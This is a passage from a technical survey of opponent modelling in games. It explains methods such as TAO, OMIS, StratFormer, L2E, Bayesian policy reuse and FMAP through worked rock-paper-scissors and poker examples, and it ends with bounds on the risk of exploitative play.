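LIAM and GSCU train by playing many games against the example opponents, which may be impossible if the opponents are people or other companies' programs. Jing, Li and colleagues (2024) propose TAO (Transformer Against Opponents) in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*. TAO learns entirely from recorded games. A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and large language models are the best-known example.

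TAO turns the record of an episode into a series of embeddings, one for each step, and averages them. It trains the encoder with two losses. The generative loss takes two episodes i and j by the same opponent, and penalises poor predictions of the actions in one from the embedding of the other:

L_gen = −average of log p(a_i | o_i, z_j),

where o_i is what the opponent observed when it took action a_i. Using different episodes forces the embedding to describe the opponent's general habits, because the details of one game don't help to predict another.

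The discriminative loss makes embeddings of the same opponent similar and those of different opponents dissimilar. If episodes i and j come from the same opponent, the loss for that pair is

−log [exp(z_i · z_j / p) / Σ_l exp(z_i · z_l / p)],

where the sum covers the other episodes in the batch and p is a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates them. The product z_i · z_j is large when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

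Next, TAO trains a response policy by imitation, using recorded games in which an approximate best response played each opponent, usually with some noise in its moves. The network learns to reproduce the best response's actions after seeing fragments of several episodes by that opponent. During play, the agent keeps the most recent episodes in its input and adapts to them without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

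Jing and colleagues tested TAO in a small football game and a game with moving particles, against an opponent that switched policy every 50 episodes. In the particle game, TAO averaged a return of 109.5 against opponents outside the training set, compared with 81.5 without the two embedding losses and 60.5 for LIAM. Leaving out the discriminative loss almost always hurt performance more than leaving out the generative one, so recognising the opponent seems to have mattered more here than imitating it.

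Wang and colleagues found that the best way to train an encoder depends on how its embeddings will be used. They compared an encoder trained only to separate policies with one that also learned to imitate them. Given a few games of Leduc hold'em, a simple classifier using the first encoder picked the right policy out of 500 in 58% of cases, against 39% with the second. But the second encoder was better for predicting how much a policy would win. A response policy needs both kinds of information, since two opponents that are easy to tell apart may require the same response.

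### Searching during play

OMIS, the method in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, adds search to in-context learning. It first trains a separate best response to each of ten opponents, as earlier methods do. It then records games between each opponent and its best response, and trains a single transformer on the recordings. OMIS still has to train the separate responses, but the agent doesn't have to choose among them during play.

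The transformer's input contains the current state, fragments of the opponent's earlier episodes and its moves so far in the current one. From this input, the network's actor predicts the best response's next action, its imitator predicts the opponent's next action, and its critic predicts the agent's return from the rest of the episode.

Before each move, the agent uses all three to simulate several short continuations for every legal action. The imitator supplies the opponent's moves and the actor supplies the agent's own. After L further steps the simulation stops, and the critic estimates the value V of the position it has reached. The estimated value of action a in state s is then

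Q(s, a) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^L r_L + γ^(L+1) V),

where r₀ to r_L are the simulated rewards and γ is the discount factor. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate if the size of that estimate exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it follows the actor. Jing and colleagues treat the size of the estimated return as a measure of confidence in the search, but this is a rough measure, because a poor opponent model can also produce a high estimate.

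OMIS was tested in predator-prey, in a foraging game where some apples take two agents to collect, and in Overcooked, where two cooks prepare dishes together. The other agents changed policy every 20 episodes, for 1,200 episodes in total. OMIS had a higher average return than LIAM, DRON, MBOM and the other methods in all three games, and its results varied less. Without the search, it did much worse against the training opponents.

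The search's benefit depended on the quality of the opponent model. When Jing and colleagues replaced OMIS's search with one that used a scripted opponent model, the agent sometimes did worse than with no search. OMIS also used each game's exact rules in its simulations. With rules learned from data, it lost some of its advantage but still beat the version without search. Jing and colleagues left two cases to future work: games with hidden information, such as poker, and opponents that keep learning.

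### Building caution into the training

OMIS learns to respond as well as possible to each training opponent. *StratFormer* (2026) instead trains a transformer to stay closer to equilibrium play against opponents with few weaknesses. Caen, Winands and Soemers developed it for Leduc hold'em, which is small enough for a computer to calculate both the equilibrium and the exact best response to any opponent.

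The network receives 25 numbers at every decision by either player. Fifteen of them record how often the opponent has folded, called or raised in different circumstances, and others describe the agent's cards, the pot and the latest actions. One part of the network predicts the opponent's next action, and another chooses the agent's action.

Training begins with the agent playing the equilibrium policy while the network learns to predict opponents. Once its predictions are good enough, the network starts to learn exploitation. The loss for its own actions is the average of

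λ · CE(equilibrium, π) + (1 − λ) · CE(best response, π),

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the agent's policy π gives low probability to the recommended actions. The weight λ depends on the opponent's exploitability ε:

λ = 0.35 · max(0, 1 − ε/0.40).

Against an opponent with exploitability 0.15, equilibrium play has a weight of about 0.22. The weight falls to zero once exploitability reaches 0.40, and the network then learns only the best response. The formula applies only during training. In a real match, the network has to infer from the opponent's behaviour how far to depart from equilibrium.

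Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer against 50 opponents, made by shifting the equilibrium policy's action probabilities in various directions. They then tested it against 12 new opponents and against the equilibrium policy. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per hand, a standard measure of winnings in poker. The gain is StratFormer's result minus the equilibrium policy's result with the same cards.

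| Test opponent | Exploitability | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0 | −0.050 |
| Passive, mild | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| Calls too often, mild | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Calls too often, strong | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Loose and aggressive, strong | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Raises wildly, mild | 0.46 | +0.173 |
| Raises wildly, strong | 1.26 | +0.821 |

The average gain against the 12 opponents was 0.106, but it falls to about 0.04 without the opponent in the last row. Caen and colleagues say the loss to the mild over-caller probably came from bluffing too often against a player who rarely folds. They conclude that an accurate opponent model isn't enough and that the policy must also learn how to use it.

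Learning in two phases seems to have made StratFormer safer. A version that learned only best responses, without a separate modelling phase, had a similar average gain of 0.102 but lost 0.101 against the equilibrium policy. A version with λ fixed at 0.5 lost an average of 0.042 against the exploitable opponents. The results for these variants are less precise than those for the full system, because Caen and colleagues tested them over 1,500 hands instead of three runs of 3,000.

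StratFormer's test opponents came from the same procedure as its training opponents, and each kept the same policy throughout. If an opponent changed halfway through a match, the action frequencies in the input would still include its old behaviour. The network could learn to rely on recent actions instead, but Caen and colleagues leave changing opponents to future work.

### Adapting the weights during play

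An agent can also adapt by continuing to train during the match. This is normally slow, but well-chosen starting weights can make it much faster. *L2E* (Learning to Exploit; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) searches for a "base policy" that becomes a good response after only a few updates. It uses meta-learning, which means training a system to learn new tasks quickly.

Let θ be the weights of the base policy and L_i(θ) its loss against opponent i, defined as minus its expected return. After a few games, the agent moves its weights in the direction that reduces this loss:

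θ_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ),

where ∇L_i is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary training would minimise the sum of the losses L_i(θ) before adaptation. L2E minimises the sum of L_i(θ_i), the losses after adaptation. The base policy can therefore be mediocre against every opponent, provided that a small change makes it good.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this in rock-paper-scissors. Their base policy ended up close to uniform play. Against an opponent that always played rock, it switched almost entirely to paper in three updates. A network trained to imitate uniform play adapted much more slowly, although it started with nearly the same behaviour.

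In Leduc hold'em, Wu and colleagues also allowed three updates against each opponent. The table compares the average returns of L2E, MAML (the general meta-learning method on which L2E builds), and an agent that fits an explicit opponent model during the same adaptation period.

| Opponent | L2E | MAML | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 | −0.01 |
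| Plays according to its cards | 0.38 | −1.42 | −0.13 |
| Approximate equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Sees both players' cards | −1.15 | −2.93 | −1.82 |

L2E did best against every opponent except the random one. It differed from MAML mainly in its training opponents. MAML trained against hand-written or random policies, while L2E generated opponents that were difficult for its current base policy.

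When an agent updates its weights from a handful of games, luck can push them in the wrong direction. Jing and colleagues argue that such methods are unstable without careful tuning. In their tests of OMIS, methods that kept training during play had very uneven results across opponents, though the tests didn't include L2E. If an opponent switches policy, the agent is also left with weights adapted to the old behaviour, unless the agent returns to the base policy.

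### Opponents outside the training set

A theorem about OMIS describes what an in-context agent does with an opponent it has never met. It concerns the version without search. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent treats an unseen opponent as the training opponent whose action probabilities are closest in KL divergence, and plays the best response to that one. If p(a) is the true probability of action a and q(a) its probability under a training opponent, the divergence is

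KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)].

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as q becomes worse at predicting actions drawn from p. It is the natural measure here because, as more actions are observed, the training opponent with the smallest divergence makes those actions most probable.

The closest opponent in this sense may still lead the agent to the wrong response. In the rock-paper-scissors example above, the divergence from C is 0.23 for A and 0.16 for B. An agent that knows only A and B would mistake C for B and play rock, losing 0.05 per game when scissors would win 0.15. More evidence would make the agent more confident in this mistake. After 100 typical games against C, the record would be about 2,000 times as probable under B as under A.

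Searching doesn't necessarily correct the error. Another theorem by Jing and colleagues guarantees that OMIS's search improves on the actor's policy, but only against the opponent the agent believes it is facing. If the agent mistakes C for B, the imitator will predict B's moves in the simulations, and rock will still appear the best choice.

The theorem about recognition also makes the idealised assumptions that the network has learned its training data perfectly and that the opponent's policy doesn't affect how often each situation occurs. The second fails in football, where the opponent's policy affects where the ball goes. A real network may also respond to an unfamiliar opponent with something between the responses it has learned, which could be better or worse than copying one of them.

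OMIS predicted unseen opponents less accurately than familiar ones. Its imitator's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 46.4% in predator-prey, from 63.1% to 56.3% in the foraging game and from 79.8% to 64.4% in Overcooked. OMIS still outperformed the other methods when all the test opponents were new. But the opponents all came from a single population of capable policies, so the new ones may have closely resembled the training opponents.

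Comparing returns against seen and unseen opponents can also be misleading, because some opponents are weaker than others. TAO scored slightly higher against unseen opponents than against seen ones in both of its test games, and unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Inferring subgoals can also help with unseen opponents, as in *Opponent Modeling Based on Subgoal Inference*. A new opponent may pursue a new combination of familiar subgoals, even if no training opponent behaves like it overall.

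### Choosing the training opponents

The choice of training opponents can matter more than the choice of method. Jing and colleagues replaced two of the five training opponents in the particle game, then tested against a mix of seen and unseen opponents. TAO's average return fell from 101.6 to 35.3 and LIAM's from 70.5 to 27.6, so TAO with the new training set scored lower than LIAM with the original one. They attribute such changes to differences in the strength of the training opponents.

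Generating many opponents doesn't guarantee variety. Wang and colleagues created policies from neural networks with random weights and found that the standard way of choosing the weights made the policies all behave alike, so they had to design a different method to get distinct ones.

Even then, an agent had little to gain from telling the random policies apart. In Leduc hold'em, a response policy trained with meaningless embeddings earned 2.29 per game against them, out of a possible 3.17. With embeddings computed from the opponents' network weights, it earned only 2.12. The weight-based embeddings contained little usable information, but the high score with meaningless embeddings also shows that one general response could exploit most of these opponents without adapting to each one.

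L2E therefore generates opponents that are both difficult and different from each other. To make an opponent difficult, it lets the base policy adapt to that opponent, then trains the opponent to reduce the adapted policy's reward. Selecting for difficulty alone would work poorly, because the hardest opponent to exploit plays the equilibrium, and the base policy gains nothing by adapting to it. L2E therefore also rewards new opponents for producing different sequences of states and actions from the existing ones. In a football game, removing either the difficulty or the diversity objective lowered final performance, and removing both made adaptation unstable.

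*An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* applies a similar idea to opponent modelling in general. Its framework, OEOM, keeps generating opponents of different strengths and styles throughout training, so that the agent later meets fewer behaviours that are completely new to it. *ROTATE* (2025) does the same for cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, alternating between improving the agent and generating teammates that expose its weaknesses. These methods cover more of the possible opponents than a fixed list does, but how much they cover still depends on how they measure difficulty and variety. For example, two poker policies may produce very similar games and differ only in how often they bluff with a jack, but that difference can be enough to change the best response.

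## Inferring the current opponent during play

A response policy trained on many opponents is useful only if the agent can work out which one it is facing. One approach is to list the possible opponent policies, usually called types, in advance and give each a starting probability, known as the prior. After every observed action, the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule to get the posterior, as MBOM does for its levels of reasoning.

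### Beliefs about types

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors is one of two types. Type A plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Type B plays scissors 50% of the time and rock and paper 25% each. Rock is twice as likely from A as from B, so each rock doubles the odds that the opponent is type A. Each scissors halves them, and paper leaves them unchanged. If the agent starts with even odds and sees six rocks, two papers and two scissors, the odds of A rise to 16 to 1.

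The agent can average the types' action probabilities, weighted by the posterior, and play the best response to that average instead of settling on one type. At odds of 16 to 1, the average opponent plays about 49% rock, 25% paper and 26% scissors, so the best response is paper. Paper stays best until the odds fall to 2 to 1, when rock becomes equally good.

In games with several moves, the agent has to average complete plans of play. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, warns that averaging the action probabilities separately at each decision can give the wrong expected return, because some opponent types may reach a given decision more often than others.

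Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, found that the choice of prior can affect an agent's long-term performance. This may be because the agent's early actions depend on the prior and influence both what the other agent does next and what the agent observes.

### Bayesian policy reuse

An agent can also infer the opponent's type from its own returns. Bayesian policy reuse (BPR) was originally a method for a single agent facing an unknown task. The agent has a library of policies and a performance model P(u | τ, π), which is the probability of earning return u when it uses policy π on task τ. After episode t, it updates its belief β about the task:

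β_t(τ) ∝ P(u_t | τ, π_t) β_{t−1}(τ).

The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. When the agent faces an opponent, τ is the opponent's policy, and the library contains a best response to each known policy.

To choose its next policy, the agent calculates the highest expected return under its current belief, then picks the policy most likely to exceed it. Suppose the agent believes there is a 60% chance that the opponent is type A and a 40% chance that it is type B. One policy earns 5 against either type, while another earns 12 against B and nothing against A. The highest expected return is 5, and only the riskier policy can exceed it, so BPR picks that one even though its expected return is 4.8. The result will also reveal the opponent's type.

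*Identifying and tracking switching, non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) applied BPR to opponents that switch policies, with the aim of recognising each policy within a few interactions. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues) presented an extension, BPR+, that also learns responses to new opponents during play. The BPR+ experiments used repeated games with a single state.

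*A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) points out that returns alone may not distinguish opponent types. In a cooperative game where any mismatch between partners earns zero, a failed episode rules out only one of the partner's possible policies. If the partner has six policies and switches to a new one, the agent fails once with its old response, then tries the other five in random order. It succeeds on the fourth episode on average, and the partner may have switched again by then.

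Deep BPR+ also uses the opponent's actions. A neural network estimates the opponent's policy by learning to imitate its recent moves, and the agent measures the KL divergence between this estimate and each stored opponent policy. Each stored policy's weight is the sum of all the divergences divided by that policy's divergence, so closer policies get more weight. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 7, 3.5 and 1.75, or 57%, 29% and 14% after rescaling. The agent multiplies BPR's belief in each policy by its weight.

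Zheng and colleagues justify the multiplication by treating the returns and the actions as independent evidence. This is questionable, because the return depends partly on the opponent's actions, so the agent may count some evidence twice. However, the weights favour the closer policy much less strongly than Bayes' rule would. If two policies have divergences of 0.1 and 0.2, a typical record of 100 moves is about 22,000 times as probable under the closer policy, but Deep BPR+ gives it only twice the weight. This may make it easier for the agent to recover when the opponent switches.

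BPR+ and Deep BPR+ can also detect an opponent outside the library. The agent calculates how probable its returns would have been against each known type and averages these probabilities over the last n episodes. If the average is below a threshold for every type, the agent starts learning a new response. Deep BPR+ speeds up this learning with a network whose first layers already contain features useful against the known opponents.

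Zheng and colleagues tested the methods in two cooperative grid games and a small football game, where the other agent had five or six policies. BPR+ became much less accurate at identifying these policies when switches were frequent, while Deep BPR+ remained fairly accurate. In the tests with unknown policies, however, the other agent kept the same policy until the learner had finished learning a new response, and a real opponent might switch sooner.

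Later variants address other limitations. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) extends BPR to opponents that reason about the agent. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Opponent Exploitation Based on Bayesian Strategy Inference and Policy Tracking*, update the belief within episodes as well as between them. Rizvee's (2024) method detects switches from the opponent's actions alone, by keeping a running measure of how badly the assumed policy predicts those actions, so it can be used in continuous tasks with no regular episode returns.

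### Forgetting and detecting switches

Bayes' rule over fixed types assumes that the opponent never changes, so it can leave the agent far too confident. Against type A in rock-paper-scissors, the odds of A double every four games on average, typically reaching around 1,024 to 1 after about 40 games. If the opponent then switches to B, the odds halve every four games on average. A greedy agent keeps playing paper until the odds fall to 2 to 1, which takes nine halvings, or 36 games on average. Paper loses 0.25 points per game against B, so the agent loses about 9 points before it stops playing paper.

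The delay grows with the length of the record. After 1,000 games against A, the agent would need almost 1,000 more before it stopped playing paper.

One solution is to cap the odds at 16 to 1, so that three halvings bring them down to 2 to 1. If the cap were lifted at the switch, this would take 12 games on average and lose 3 points. Keeping the cap in force reduces that to about 8.5 games and 2 points, because any rock played while the odds are at the cap has no effect.

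A similar limit follows from assuming that the opponent might switch before any game. If the probability of a switch is h, the agent adjusts its probability p of type A before each game:

p becomes (1 − h)p + h(1 − p).

With h = 1/17, or about 6%, the odds before a game can never exceed 16 to 1.

The cap also causes false alarms. Even if the opponent stays with A, chance runs of scissors bring the capped odds down to 2 to 1 or lower about an eighth of the time. The agent then plays rock, which earns nothing against A. As a result, it scores about 3 points fewer per 100 games than it would by always playing paper.

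A recency window, which includes only the latest games, involves the same trade-off. With a window of 20 games, the agent typically abandons paper about eight games after the switch, but it also wrongly abandons paper in about 17% of games against A. With a window of 100, it wrongly does so in well under 1% of games, but it takes about 48 games to react to the switch and loses 12 points. TAO uses a recency window, since its input contains only the opponent's most recent episodes. Jing and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, TAO acts as if it drew one opponent from the posterior and responded to that one.

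The agent can also discount old evidence gradually by multiplying the log odds by a number λ below 1 before each update. With λ = 0.95, it typically reacts to the switch after about ten games and has false alarms in about 7% of games. This is nearly as fast as the 20-game window, with fewer than half as many false alarms.

Alternatively, the agent can keep its whole record until a statistical test suggests that the opponent has changed. Suppose it checks every block of ten games and discards the record if scissors outnumber rocks by at least three. This happens in 3% of blocks against A and 51% against B. The agent would notice the switch after about 20 games, but against an unchanging A it would wrongly discard its record about once every 320 games.

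*Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) presents DriftER, a method guaranteed to detect opponent switches with high probability. DriftER outperformed earlier methods in the prisoner's dilemma and in Power TAC, a simulated electricity market. DiGiovanni (2021) gives an example of a game in which an agent's total regret grows in proportion to the length of play if it fails to adapt. He also proves a near-optimal regret bound for a method that combines change detection with a learned model, assuming opponents stay fixed between switches.

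### GSCU's continuous posterior

Even a well-tuned list of types works poorly if the opponent falls between them. Suppose the opponent plays rock and scissors 37.5% of the time each and paper 25%, exactly halfway between A and B. Because rock and scissors are equally common, the odds of A against B drift up and down at random. After many games, the agent will usually be almost certain that the opponent is one or the other. It plays paper about half the time, which earns nothing on average, although rock would earn an average of 0.125 per game.

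Fu and colleagues therefore avoid what they call the "discrete and ineffective decision" about the opponent's type. GSCU computes a posterior over the opponent's embedding during play, and an embedding can represent policies between the training opponents as well as the training opponents themselves. For an embedding z, Bayes' rule becomes

p(z | observed play) ∝ p(z) × p(a₁ | s₁, z) × p(a₂ | s₂, z) × …,

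where a₁, a₂ and so on are the opponent's observed actions and s₁, s₂ the situations in which it took them. The decoder supplies the probability of each action. The usual prior p(z) for a variational autoencoder is the bell curve N(0, I), because training has already pulled the embeddings towards it.

There are infinitely many possible embeddings, so the agent can't update the probability of each one separately. Fu and colleagues list variational inference among their method's techniques. It approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution q(z), usually a bell curve for each number in the embedding. The standard procedure keeps the decoder's weights fixed and adjusts q in small steps to maximise the same kind of objective used to train the autoencoder.

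For example, suppose the embedding is a single number z, and the decoder predicts rock with probability 0.375 + 0.125z, scissors with 0.375 − 0.125z and paper with 0.25. Type A is z = 1, type B is z = −1, and the opponent halfway between them is z = 0. After ten rocks, five papers and five scissors, the posterior has a mean of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. After 200 games with the same proportions, the mean is about 0.9 and the standard deviation about 0.2. The agent's estimate moves closer to A as the evidence grows, and the standard deviation measures the remaining uncertainty.

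A continuous posterior can also become out of date. If the opponent switches to B after 200 games as A, and the agent weights all its observations equally, the agent keeps playing paper for about another 100 games. With only the two types and no cap, it would do so for nearly 200. How quickly the agent adapts therefore depends on how much past play it includes and how often it updates q. Updating after every action gives the fastest response but takes the most computation, while updating after each episode means playing the whole episode with the old estimate.

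*Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* describes a method much like GSCU that also combines learned embeddings with online Bayesian updates. Some recent work has returned to discrete types. In *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models*, Yu, Su and Lu train an autoencoder to produce a small set of types, then maintain a Bayesian belief over them. This avoids defining the types by hand and makes the belief update simple, but opponents that fall between types remain a problem.

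### Learning the types during play

*Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, ESL, that keeps revising the types themselves. ESL starts with a few "prototypes", each a set of action probabilities. The agent has a separate belief about each opponent but uses the same prototypes for all of them.

After each observed action, ESL applies Bayes' rule and then adjusts the result so that every prototype keeps a minimum probability. With two prototypes, a minimum of 1/17 would cap the odds at 16 to 1. The agent also revises the prototypes after every few observations, moving each one towards the observed actions in proportion to that prototype's probability before those actions. If an opponent starts behaving differently, the agent can therefore change both which prototype it considers most likely and what that prototype predicts.

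Shukla and colleagues tested ESL in four cooperative, four coordination and four adversarial games, each with three actions per player. A single learner faced three opponents for 1,000 rounds. The opponents switched every 200 rounds and also had a 1% chance of switching in any round. The main measure was post-switch regret, which compares the learner's payoffs in the 100 rounds after each switch with the expected payoff of the best response to the opponent's true policy.

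| Method | Average post-switch regret |
|---|---|
| ESL | 163.0 |
| Online EM, which also learns types during play | 187.1 |
| Bayes' rule with fixed prototypes | 203.6 |
| Fixed prototypes with an assumed chance of switching | 207.8 |

The method in the last row predicted the opponents' actions best but had the highest regret. This can happen because a prediction error, whether small or large, reduces the agent's payoff only if it changes the agent's best response. Suppose an opponent plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. A forecast of 34%, 31% and 35% has a log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, of 1.09, but it leads the agent to play rock, which earns nothing on average. A forecast of 90%, 5% and 5% has a much worse log loss of 1.55, but it leads the agent to play paper, which earns an average of 0.25 per game.

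Much of ESL's advantage came from learning the prototypes. Regret rose by 40.7 without this learning, while giving each opponent its own prototypes made no clear difference. The fixed prototypes in the last row were random, however, so a switch-aware method with well-chosen types might have done better. In a separate test, ESL's advantage was clearest after large changes in the opponent's action probabilities, but Online EM did better after medium ones.

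The comparison did not include GSCU, OMIS or other methods that train on opponents in advance. Shukla and colleagues also note that their opponents switched regardless of what the agent did, and that they tested ESL only in repeated games without changing states.

### Inference when cards stay hidden

In poker, the agent often sees an action without knowing which card led to it. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the king and bets, and the opponent folds. The opponent held the jack or the queen with equal probability, so the probability of the fold is

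½ × (probability of folding a jack) + ½ × (probability of folding a queen).

An opponent that always folds jacks and never folds queens has the same overall fold rate as one that folds each card half the time. If the agent ignored folds and counted only the hands it sees, it would wrongly conclude that the opponent never folds a jack, because every jack revealed after a bet is one that the opponent chose to call with.

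If the agent has a list of opponent types, it can account for hidden events by adding up each type's probability over all the possible events. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) does this in goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. The agent sees only who won each bid, so the calculation covers every sequence of opponent bids consistent with those results. The paper also trains a second network to predict the opponent's identity from the playing agent's internal memory, which tests whether the agent has learned to infer it without an explicit calculation.

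Ganzfried shows that a list of types can mislead the agent even when nothing is hidden and the opponent never changes. The proof is about Bayesian best response (BBR), which draws a few policies from the prior before play and then weights them with Bayes' rule. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays each move one third of the time, and the agent has drawn these three policies.

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
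|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

An equal mixture of the three would match the opponent exactly. But after 300 games with 100 of each move, policy 1 is about 600 times as probable as policy 3 and far more probable than policy 2. More games make the agent even more certain of policy 1. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, but on the assumption that the opponent uses one policy from the list throughout.

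Ganzfried's alternative, called FMAP, searches all possible opponent policies for the one with the highest posterior density. It describes a policy by the probability y_r of each sequence r of the opponent's actions, and maximises

Σ_r (α_r − 1) log y_r + Σ_t log(Σ_r q_r y_r).

The numbers α_r express the prior. In the second part, the inner sum covers the sequences consistent with what the agent saw in hand t, and q_r is the relative probability of the hidden cards. For the fold above, this gives half the probability of folding a jack plus half the probability of folding a queen. If every α_r is at least 1, every local maximum of the function is also a global maximum, so a standard optimisation method can find the best policy.

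Ganzfried proves that the estimate converges to a fixed opponent's true policy as long as the agent keeps playing in ways that reveal enough about that policy. A greedy agent may not do this. If its best response is always to check, for example, it never learns how the opponent reacts to a bet.

In a test against 100 random opponents in Kuhn poker, FMAP earned 0.573 per hand after 3,000 hands, almost as much as the 0.576 earned by true best responses. The most profitable equilibrium policy earned 0.173. BBR earned 0.557 with only ten sampled policies, so its rougher model was less accurate than FMAP's but still captured most of the benefit in this small game. The opponents came from the same prior that the methods used, which favoured these methods.

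FMAP becomes slow in larger games because it estimates the opponent's behaviour in every possible situation. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* introduces two faster methods. Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction (OISR) estimates behaviour only in situations that could have occurred in the observed games, and leaves the rest at the prior. It divides each ambiguous observation among the possible explanations. If the current model folds 80% of jacks and 20% of queens, the fold above counts as 0.8 of a jack and 0.2 of a queen. OISR then re-estimates the policy from these fractional counts, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

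In tests on Leduc hold'em and a small negotiation game, OISR was on average 269 times as fast as FMAP when the learner moved first and 32 times as fast when it moved second, and the two methods had similar results. In a larger version of the negotiation game, some FMAP calculations had not finished after six days.

The other method, Strategy Library Mixture Estimation (SLME), uses a list of known policies but assumes that the opponent may choose a different one for each game. It estimates how often the opponent chooses each policy, so it can detect the equal mixture that BBR misses.

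The two methods need very different amounts of data. The experiments measured regret as a fraction of the regret from treating the opponent as random. In online Leduc hold'em, SLME brought this fraction below 0.01 within 110 hands when the opponent was a policy from its library or a mixture of those policies. Against opponents outside the library, OISR averaged 0.49 over the 4,680 hands and FMAP averaged 0.54, while SLME and the other methods did worse than assuming random play would have. In a separate test with recorded games, OISR took 46,800 hands to reach 0.058.

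Both methods assume a fixed opponent, and a recency window would leave them with less data. If the opponent changed every few hundred hands, OISR would have far too little data, but SLME could still have enough, provided its library covered the opponent's new policy.

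## What greedy play risks and what conservative play gives up

Any method of predicting an opponent will sometimes be wrong. A greedy policy can then lose reward, while a conservative policy keeps its guarantee but earns less when the prediction is right. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) measures both losses against the best response to the opponent's true policy. An agent's "missed opportunity" is the most it can fall short of this response when its belief is correct, and its "risk" is the most it can fall short when its belief may be wrong.

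Li and colleagues use the example of matching pennies, where the agent earns +1 if the two players' choices match and −1 if they don't. A greedy agent has a missed opportunity of 0. But if it expects heads from an opponent that always plays tails, it earns −1 when it could have earned +1, so its risk is 2. An agent that chooses at random averages 0 against everyone, so its missed opportunity and risk are both 1. Playing greedily with probability λ and at random otherwise gives a missed opportunity of 1 − λ and a risk of 1 + λ. They prove that no policy can reduce one of these without increasing the other.

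### How accurate the prediction must be

The risk in matching pennies comes from a completely wrong prediction, and most errors are smaller. Suppose all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the opponent's true action probabilities are p, and the agent predicts q. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the differences:

e = ½ Σ_b |p(b) − q(b)|.

If the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and the agent predicts 45%, 30% and 25%, then e is 0.05.

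Write u(a, p) for the expected payoff of action a against p. Since no payoff exceeds 1 in size, the error can change the estimated payoff of any action by at most 2e. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, use a similar inequality to argue that a small modelling error costs little. Let a* be the best response to the true policy and â the best response to the prediction. Then

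u(â, p) ≥ u(â, q) − 2e ≥ u(a*, q) − 2e ≥ u(a*, p) − 4e.

The middle step holds because â is the best response to q. Greedy play therefore earns at most 4e less than the true best response. If the true best response beats the minimax value by more than 4e, greedy play also beats the minimax value. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the true best response gains 0.25 over the minimax value, so greedy play beats that value for any error e below 1/16.

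This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a prediction error doesn't lower the agent's payoff unless it changes the agent's response. Against the 50-25-25 opponent, the agent chooses paper whenever it predicts rock more than a third of the time and scissors less than a third. The error must reach 1/12 before rock can look as good as paper, and playing rock would still break even on average. It must reach 1/6 before the agent can choose scissors, which would lose on average.

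The bound also assumes that the agent plays an exact best response to its prediction. If a learned policy falls short of that response by d, the possible loss rises to 4e + d. Wang and colleagues' tests on Leduc hold'em showed that d can be large.

Greedy play also ignores how uncertain the prediction is. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a policy's expected payoff against a distribution of possible opponents equals its payoff against the average opponent. Suppose one agent is certain that its opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Another believes its opponent always plays the same move, with a 50% chance that it is rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Playing greedily, both choose paper and expect to earn 0.25 in the next game. But the second agent believes there is a 25% chance that its opponent always plays scissors, in which case paper loses every game.

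### Errors over a long episode

Each game of rock-paper-scissors starts afresh, but in a longer game an unexpected action can lead to a situation that the agent's plan did not allow for. If the prediction has an error of e at each decision, we can think of the real opponent as following the model except with probability e each time. With an error of 0.05, the chance that the opponent departs from the model at least once in 20 decisions is about 64%.

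If the return for the whole episode lies between −1 and 1, the loss after T opponent decisions can reach 4Te, where e is the error at each decision. With 20 decisions and an available gain of 0.25, e would have to be below 1/320 to guarantee a net gain. This is again a worst case, since many departures have little effect on the result.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, derive a related bound for agents that learn from simulated play. The part that comes from the opponent models is

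2r_max (k + 1) Σ_j ε_j,

where r_max is the largest reward, k the number of simulated steps and ε_j the error in the model of opponent j. Errors therefore add up over opponents as well as steps. Their method uses the less accurate models for fewer steps. In a ten-step simulation with model errors of 0.02 and 0.05, the agent would use the first model throughout and the second for only four steps. After that, it would ask the second opponent directly for its action, which is possible only if the opponent is willing to answer.

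### Why predictions go wrong

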